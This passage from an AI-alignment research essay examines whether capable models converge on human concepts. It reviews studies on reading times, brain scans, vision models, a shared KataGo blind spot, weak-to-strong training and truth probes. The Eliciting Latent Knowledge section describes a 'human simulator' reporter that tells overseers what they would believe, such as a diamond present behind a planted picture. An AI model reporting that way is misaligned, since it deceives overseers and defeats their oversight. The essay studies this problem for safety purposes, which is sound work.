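The curve places concepts on a single line from worse to better, with human concepts at one point along it. Critics object that concepts can differ in many ways at once, so a model could go from subhuman to superhuman without its concepts ever resembling ours. For example, radiologists might detect a disease with 90% accuracy from the shape of a shadow on a scan. A model that relies on the scan's texture might improve from 60% to 95%, passing the radiologists' accuracy without ever using their concept.

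Models also don't improve at everything at the same rate. If a third of a model's concepts were cruder than ours, a third were similar and a third were better, people would struggle to understand the whole system, even if its average ability matched ours.

Defenders of the curve reply that good concepts are scarce, so learners with similar resources should find the same ones. In their view, an image classifier's strange concepts are bad ones that work only because labelling photographs is a narrow task. This disagreement is partly testable, because a weak network should make roughly the same mistakes as a young child if all learners improve along the same path. If they can take different paths, the network's mistakes could be unlike any person's, and likeness to people need not peak at human performance.

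### Predicting words better than people do

Language models passed people at predicting text several years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than average. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. It is unclear whether that was because people struggled with how models divide text into tokens, or because the filter left out words, such as rare names, that models predict unusually well.

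Reading times offer a way to compare the predictions themselves. People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is for a model by its **surprisal**:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding text)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as a word's length, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. A large improvement means that readers tend to take longer on words to which the model assigns low probability.

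Early studies found that better language models predicted people's reading times more accurately. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite among newer models. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and another came from eye tracking of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. On both sets, the smallest model in each family predicted reading times best, and larger models did worse. The reading times predicted from the larger models were too short for names, nouns and adjectives.

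Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that surprisal from most models of contemporary size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. That is less than 1% of the 300 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models. Likeness to human readers therefore rose and then fell, much as Olah's curve would suggest, though that curve is about concepts rather than predictions.

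### Why stronger models expect different words

One explanation for why larger language models fit human reading times less well is that they predict words better than human readers do. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, divided the words in four collections of reading times into five groups by frequency. The decline in fit was steepest for the rarest fifth, which larger models predicted much more accurately than smaller models did.

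Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute this to superhuman memory. In their example, a large model expects the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", but many readers never learned the fact or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also retain the text in their context window almost perfectly. When a passage repeats, they assign probabilities close to 1 to the repeated words, but human readers do not speed up nearly as much as those probabilities would predict.

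Another explanation is that eye movements depend on fairly shallow predictions. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, note that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, while a brain response associated with its meaning arrives after 300 to 500. The eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully combined the meanings of the words so far. They found that a word's frequency, or its probability given only the word before it, generally correlated better with reading times than its probability given more of the preceding words. Pythia models also predicted reading times best at about the stage of training when their word probabilities most resembled these simple statistics.

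If this is right, the early models' predictions were shallow in the same way as the predictions that guide people's eyes, and their concepts were not especially human. We could then infer little from the later decline about whether a model understands a sentence as people do.

### Human-like predictions inside larger models

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies missed models' likeness to humans because they took surprisal only from the final layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues also applied the model's output step to earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. They tested 21 models on 15 sets of human data, including reading times and brain responses.

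Surprisal from earlier layers usually fitted fast measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, much better than surprisal from the last layers. On one set of reading times, adding surprisal improved the fit by an average of about 24.5, in the paper's units, for the first fifth of the layers and 1.8 for the last fifth. With each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted human reading data as well as smaller ones or better.

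Larger models tend to have more layers, so searching for the best layer gives them more chances of a good score. This can't explain the whole result, because on the reading data where the trend had changed most, typically about 80% of the internal layers in models with at least a billion parameters beat the best final-layer score in the same family. However, larger models still did worse on one task in which people chose between two possible next words, and results across 13 languages were mixed.

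The early layers' predictions also resembled simple word-pair statistics, which fits Michaelov and Levy's explanation. A larger model may therefore compute a human-like prediction before it computes a superhuman one. This is encouraging for premise 4, since the stronger model still contains something human-like. But an overseer who read the early layers would learn what a person might expect, while the model's behaviour depended on later layers that made different predictions.

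### When larger models still become more human-like

The decline does not appear in every text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with three sets of eye-tracking data. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time readers spent on each word. Each number is an average over the later stages of training. The eye-tracking sets differ in size, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

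| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fitted reading times better for the novel but worse for the news reports and encyclopaedia-style passages, possibly because news and encyclopaedia articles contain more facts that a large model has learned and a reader hasn't. The study did not test this explanation. English has at least one counterexample too. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) reports that the medium-sized GPT-2 consistently fitted reading times better than the small one on OneStop, a recent dataset with unusually many readers.

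Reading times are therefore weak evidence against premise 4. They measure whether a model's predictions match the words a reader expects, and two people who share the concept of a city can differ about whether to expect "Tupelo". Reading times matter more for concepts that depend on human limitations, because a model then has to represent what a reader knows separately from the model's own information.

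### Brain activity and model size

Brain scans allow a more direct comparison of representations. Usually, people read or listen to text in a scanner, and researchers give the same text to a model. The researchers then fit a linear function that predicts each person's brain activity from the model's activations, and score it by how well its predictions correlate with the recorded activity.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such studies published since 2023. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, each doubling of model size raised the prediction score by about the same amount. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the platonic representation hypothesis, with brains and models converging on the same representation of the world.

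However, some of this increase may come from the method. A larger model usually has more activations per word, which gives the linear function more numbers to combine. In one study the review covers, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Once they controlled for the number of activations, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In another, models trained on only 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, were already almost as brain-like as models trained on billions. They did not become more brain-like as they got better at predicting words.

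In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared 34 training snapshots of models in eight sizes with activity in the human language network, a set of brain areas that respond to language. The models became more like the brain as their grasp of grammar improved, but this likeness was less closely linked to the knowledge and reasoning they continued to gain afterwards. Early in training, models that predicted words better were also more like the brain, but this relationship faded once the models passed human proficiency.

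This suggests a plateau more than a move towards alien concepts. The language network seems to deal mainly with the structure of language, so models may already have learned most of what it represents. The concepts people use to judge code or research depend on other parts of the brain, so the language network's activity is weak evidence about them.

### Vision models that stopped becoming more like people

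For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the visual responses of people and monkeys better. Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argue in *Better Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mean Better Models of Biology* (2025) that this trend has ended. On three benchmarks, likeness to primate vision levelled off, and in some cases declined, as networks reached or exceeded human accuracy. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newer networks use visual strategies that primates do not.

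A 2022 study by Thomas Fel and colleagues, from the same research group, supports this. It compared the parts of a photograph that people use to recognise an object with the parts that 84 networks use. The more accurate networks tended to rely on different parts than people do. A network can therefore share the category "dog" with people, and apply it more accurately, while using different evidence. Its labels would look like people's on ordinary photographs but could differ on unusual ones.

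Developers can reverse some of the decline in likeness to humans. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, trained a model to pick the same odd one out of three pictures as people do, then used its judgements to adjust other vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements more closely, both on fine distinctions and on broad categories such as animals and vehicles. They also did better on several standard tests of machine vision.

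This result is good news for overseers but doesn't support the argument from convergence. According to that argument, capable models will develop human concepts on their own, whereas these models needed human judgements as training data. Such training may also not help where a superhuman model's concepts differ most from ours, because people could not judge those cases as reliably as pictures of everyday objects.

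### A mistake that strong Go programs share

Superhuman Go programs can agree with one another and disagree with people about which groups of stones are safe. In Go, players capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Researchers discovered in 2022 that KataGo, one of the strongest programs, misjudges some large groups that form a closed loop. An opponent can slowly surround such a group, and the program treats it as safe until it is too late to save it. The same trick worked against other strong programs. Human players do not usually make this mistake, and some people have learned to exploit it to beat programs that would otherwise defeat any professional.

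The Go programs must have something like the concept of a group in danger, because they could not play so well without it. Their concept matches the human one in nearly all games but fails in a kind of position that rarely arises unless an opponent aims for it. A program can therefore be superhuman overall and still misapply a concept that ordinary players apply correctly.

Separate programs may share the error because they have similar designs and were trained by self-play. Comparing separate models catches many metamers, but it would not reveal this error because the programs would agree that the group was safe. An overseer needs an independent check, such as a person who can see that the group is surrounded. People can provide that check in Go because the rules are simple and the result soon appears on the board.

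### New mathematics in human notation

In 2026, AI developers presented mathematical results that they claimed were new. Their models had written the proofs in ordinary mathematical notation, and some proofs also had versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This seems to support premise 4, because we might expect capable models that used only concepts alien to humans to produce work that no mathematician could follow.

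But a proof is a poor record of how its author found it. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n²:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

A model could find a result through a concept that no person has and then write a conventional proof of it. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². Someone could have discovered this by noticing the pattern 1, 4, 9, 16, or by picturing a square that grows when you add an L-shaped border. A standard written proof would be the same in either case. The formula holds for n = 1, and if it holds for the first n odd numbers, then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)², so it holds for every n.

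Training encourages models to write proofs in a human form. They learn mathematics from human texts, and a reader or a proof checker such as Lean will accept only steps that follow from stated definitions. The form of the proof therefore shows that the model can express its result in human terms. Lean confirms that the steps are valid but does not examine the activations that produced them. People also have to check that the formal statement in Lean means the same thing as the informal one.

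People can verify a proof without understanding the idea behind it. With a model's proof of several thousand lines, people might follow every line easily and still be unable to say why the model chose that route. If a single concept guided the choice, the published steps might not reveal it.

Researchers could look for such a concept using the approach they took with AlphaZero. Mathematicians would study a model's proofs, then try new problems of the same kind. If they did better than colleagues who had studied other proofs, that would suggest the concept can be taught, though not that the model represents it as people do.

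## Whether human labels pick out the right concept

Premise 5 of the argument from convergence is that human labels can pick out the concepts overseers need. Even if the first four premises hold, so that a superhuman model has the concepts people use, labelling can fail if two of those concepts fit the labels equally well, or if the wrong one fits better.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes such a case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take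 the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

The predictor must somehow account for the theft and the picture to predict the video correctly. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They have only people's answers to train it on, and two kinds of reporter could give those answers. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree whenever people are right, but if the thief leaves a picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

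Convergence does not favour either reporter. The diamond's location affects many other things, such as the weight on its pedestal, so many learners would represent it. People's beliefs affect what they say and do, so a model that predicts human behaviour would represent these beliefs too.

### Counting the labels

Suppose people label 1,000 videos by whether they believe the diamond is there. They are right about 950 of them, but a trick fools them in the other 50. The concept "a person would believe the diamond is there" fits all 1,000 labels, while "the diamond is there" fits only 950. Training that rewards agreement with the labels will favour the first concept. The table shows how this preference changes with different labels.

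| Labels used in training | Fit of the belief concept | Fit of the true concept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 labels follow a mistaken belief | 1,000 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Those 50 cases removed | 950 of 950 | 950 of 950 |
| Beliefs all correct, but 50 random slips in labelling | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| 26 of the 50 mistaken labels corrected | 974 of 1,000 | 976 of 1,000 |

Removing the disputed cases produces a tie, so the result depends on which concept is easier for the network to learn. People also don't know which of their confident answers are wrong. If they dropped every case they felt unsure about and that removed 40 of the 50 wrong answers, the belief concept would still lead 960 to 950.

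Random labeling errors also leave the two concepts fitting the labels equally well, because neither concept predicts those errors. The true concept fits better only when enough labels are correct in cases that would ordinarily fool people.

### Strong models that copy their supervisors' mistakes

The weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small model labels examples for a larger one, show how far this happens in practice. Burns and colleagues measured how often the large student gave the same answer as its small supervisor. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it 70% of the time, so 80% agreement means the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task (language, chess and reward modelling).

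Students also copied their supervisors more as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks with large gaps in size, Burns and colleagues found that using correct labels to choose when to stop training raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 points compared with using weak labels. The advantage shrank to about 5 points when they added the training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. In a few of the most successful cases, students trained with this term matched the correct labels more often than the weak labels they had learned from.

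*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, also concludes that too much training on weak labels makes a strong model overfit them. It finds that the weak model's quality and the training objective are the main limits on the strong model.

These experiments may underestimate how readily models would copy human supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, possibly because a small model's mistakes are hard for another model to fit. The students' pretraining hadn't taught them to predict what small models would say, so they probably had no ready-made counterpart to the human simulator. A model pretrained on human text could copy human mistakes more easily.

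### Probes that find something other than truth

Correct labels can also fit more than one concept. Researchers test this by training a probe on true and false statements to find a "truth direction" in the model's activations, then trying the probe on other kinds of statements.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they nearly always ranked false sentences above true ones. A probe that had learned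 "this city belongs to this country" would fail in this way, because that concept fits every label in the first set and gives the wrong answer for every sentence in the second. Probes from the middle layers scored well on both sets.

Probes trained on easier statements did poorly on harder ones, even in later layers. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model did have relevant information that the first probe missed. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the decline, and larger models might do better.

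The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, rather than just showing it the statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. The question also helped some probes generalise. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts when the prompt included the question, but the same kind of probe transferred only weakly without it.

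*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks a 2023 result by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported truth directions that carried over between sets of statements. It compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. In two of the tests, the probes did much better than the classifier, so they had found more than surface patterns. But a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was right about only 7% of "smaller than" statements in Llama-2-13B, and 55%, close to chance, in Llama-2-70B. The wording classifier got all of them wrong, as would a rule such as "the first number is the bigger one".

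Probes transfer better to new tests when they are trained on more varied statements. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of made-up answers. A probe trained directly on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction. Training on several datasets at once raised transfer to two other tests by 23 to 42 points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points in the older GPT-2 models.

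Using varied datasets works because a concept that happens to match truth in one dataset will usually fail to match it in another. The concept "what the labellers believed" is harder to eliminate because it fits the labels in every dataset that people label sincerely, whatever the subject.

### Carrying truth directions between models

If models converge, a truth direction from one model should have a counterpart in others. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds some evidence of this in 14 small language models from six families. Each model had somewhat different truth directions for different categories of fact, but the angles between these directions followed a similar pattern in every pair of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correction for measurement error. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) studies a related property, whether an answer is faithful to the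 material the model was given. Rotating one model's probes to fit an unrelated model improved transfer, but transfer was still weaker than between models of the same family.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested transfer on 110 pairings of 11 models. In each source model, they used 50 labelled questions to find a direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They then used unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map from the source's activations to the target's, and applied that map to the direction. They measured the transferred direction's improvement in accuracy as a share of the improvement from the target's own direction. If the target's own direction raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, and the transferred one raises it from 50% to 74%, the share is 80%.

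When Armstrong and colleagues fitted the map on ordinary questions, the carried direction achieved 77% of the improvement on TruthfulQA but only 16% on school science questions, which was not clearly above zero. The ordinary questions included 600 science questions, but without the candidate answers that the direction has to judge. After they added unlabelled questions with candidate answers from the two tests, the share rose to 98% on TruthfulQA and 88% on the science questions. They conclude that convergence is better described as agreement within the regions covered by the data used to fit the map.

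This could help overseers, who can supply unlabelled examples of work they cannot judge. They could find a direction in a model they understand fairly well and transfer it to a stronger one. But the map would transfer a direction that tracks what people believe just as readily as one that tracks what is true. If people's mistakes had shaped the original direction, a successfully transferred direction would reflect the same mistakes.

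### Simplicity, consistency and trusted labels

Optimists think training could still select the true concept, partly because that concept may be simpler. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the video, while a direct translator only has to encode how the predictor represents the diamond. If training favours simple solutions, it could select the translator when both fit the labels.

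This assumes that translation stays simple as models improve. If the predictor represented the vault atom by atom, the translator would need a complicated rule to find the diamond. The simulator would be no more complicated, because people would still reason the same way. A model trained on human text might also already have most of the simulator.

The true concept also has to be simple enough to make up for the mistaken labels. One way to compare the concepts is to count the bits needed to describe each one and list its exceptions. If 50 of 1,000 labels are mistaken, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of exceptions, so listing the true concept's exceptions takes about 282 bits. The true concept then has the shorter total only if its own description is more than 282 bits shorter than the belief concept's. With a million labels and the same error rate, it would have to be about 286,000 bits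 shorter. Networks don't actually do this calculation, but it shows why collecting more labels with the same mistakes makes the problem worse.

Some evidence suggests that models benefit from representing truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a simple one-layer model developed a truth direction and used it to adjust its confidence about a second claim depending on whether the first was true. A model of human text could benefit in the same way, since a writer who gets one fact wrong may get others wrong. It would benefit less from representing truths that every writer gets wrong.

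Another reply is that a false story is hard to keep consistent. If two thefts were nearly identical but only one left a torn edge of the picture visible to the camera, a human simulator would report only that one, and people who compared its answers might notice. Burns and colleagues also list consistency among the properties of a good generalisation that researchers might measure without correct labels.

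But a reporter that passes every check people can apply could still be wrong. The reply assumes that no false story passes all of them, or that finding one takes more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story will always pass, but they think a good enough check might make answering honestly take less computation than finding that story.

The most practical reply is that a few trusted labels may be enough. Small numbers of labels do work well on ordinary tests. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built from ten labelled questions achieved 96% of the usual improvement on TruthfulQA. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) finds that 30 labelled examples from a new dataset generally work better than features selected with a full set of labels from another dataset.

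Trusted labels can separate truth from belief only if they cover cases that would fool an ordinary labeller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. These labels would penalise a reporter that simulates the observers. But a reporter that simulates a better-informed person who checks for every trick the operator might know would fit the labels as well as the direct translator does. The two reporters would differ only when the AI used a trick that no person understood, and nobody could label that case. Trusted labels are therefore enough only if a reporter trained on tricks that people understand also reports correctly when the AI uses one that they don't.

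### Concepts with sharp and blurred boundaries

Truth is the easiest of the concepts overseers need, at least for ordinary facts. Learners with very different goals could agree on whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions like this, whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. For example, if somebody secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, it is plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. They think there is a good chance that answers to such questions would be enough to use powerful AI safely. AI systems would keep people safe, and people would settle the harder questions later.

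Some cases of harm are clear, such as poisoning somebody, but many are disputed. A surgeon who amputates a leg injures the patient but may save the patient's life. Whether this counts as harm depends on what would have happened otherwise and how much weight each outcome gets. Learners could agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about what counts as harm. Wentworth similarly doubts that human values are a natural abstraction, because they vary between cultures.

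Deception depends on at least two people's states of mind. In a clear case, a speaker who knows the diamond is gone tries to convince its owner that it is still there. To recognise this, a model must represent both the truth and the owner's belief, the two concepts that labels can confuse. It is less clear whether a speaker is being deceptive when they say only true things but leave out something important. Labellers may disagree about such cases, and they will miss any deception that also fools them.

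Consent depends even more on convention. Many societies require a person to be old enough, to understand what they are agreeing to, and to be free to refuse, but they set different ages and require different amounts of information. Nothing outside human practice makes 18 a better threshold than 16. A model trained on legal texts could represent all these standards, and the labels would have to show which one applies.

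### Missing, shifted and unselected concepts

Labelling can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. The first is that the concept is missing, meaning the model doesn't represent it at all. For example, a predictor might represent the vault as particles and have nothing that corresponds to "diamond". The model would then have to learn the concept entirely from the labels, including any mistakes in them.

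A concept has shifted boundaries if the model's version matches the human one in most cases but differs in some. The model might count a perfect synthetic copy as the owner's diamond, much as strong Go programs wrongly treat certain surrounded groups as safe. More labels can help only if they cover the cases where the versions differ.

A concept is present but unselected if the model represents it accurately but training teaches the model to answer using a different concept. This happens when the predictor contains the information that the diamond is gone, but the reporter learns to answer as the observers would. More labels of the same kind will not help, because they already fit the concept that training selected.

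Researchers who have correct labels for the difficult cases can partly tell these failures apart by training a new probe. The HaluEval results look like a selection failure, because a new probe scored 0.99 where the transferred ones did worse than guessing. Three-step arithmetic looks more like a missing concept. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether such sums were correct, even a probe trained on the same kind of sum scored only 0.59. The model may still have stored the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read. If a new probe does well on ordinary cases but fails on one particular kind, shifted boundaries are the more likely explanation.

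If models and people arrive at the same concepts with the same boundaries, fewer concepts will be missing or shifted, so convergence would mainly reduce the first two failures. Selection failures could remain just as common, because a model that converged with people would represent both the truth and what people believe. When the work is beyond human competence, overseers lack the correct labels they would need to tell which failure they face.
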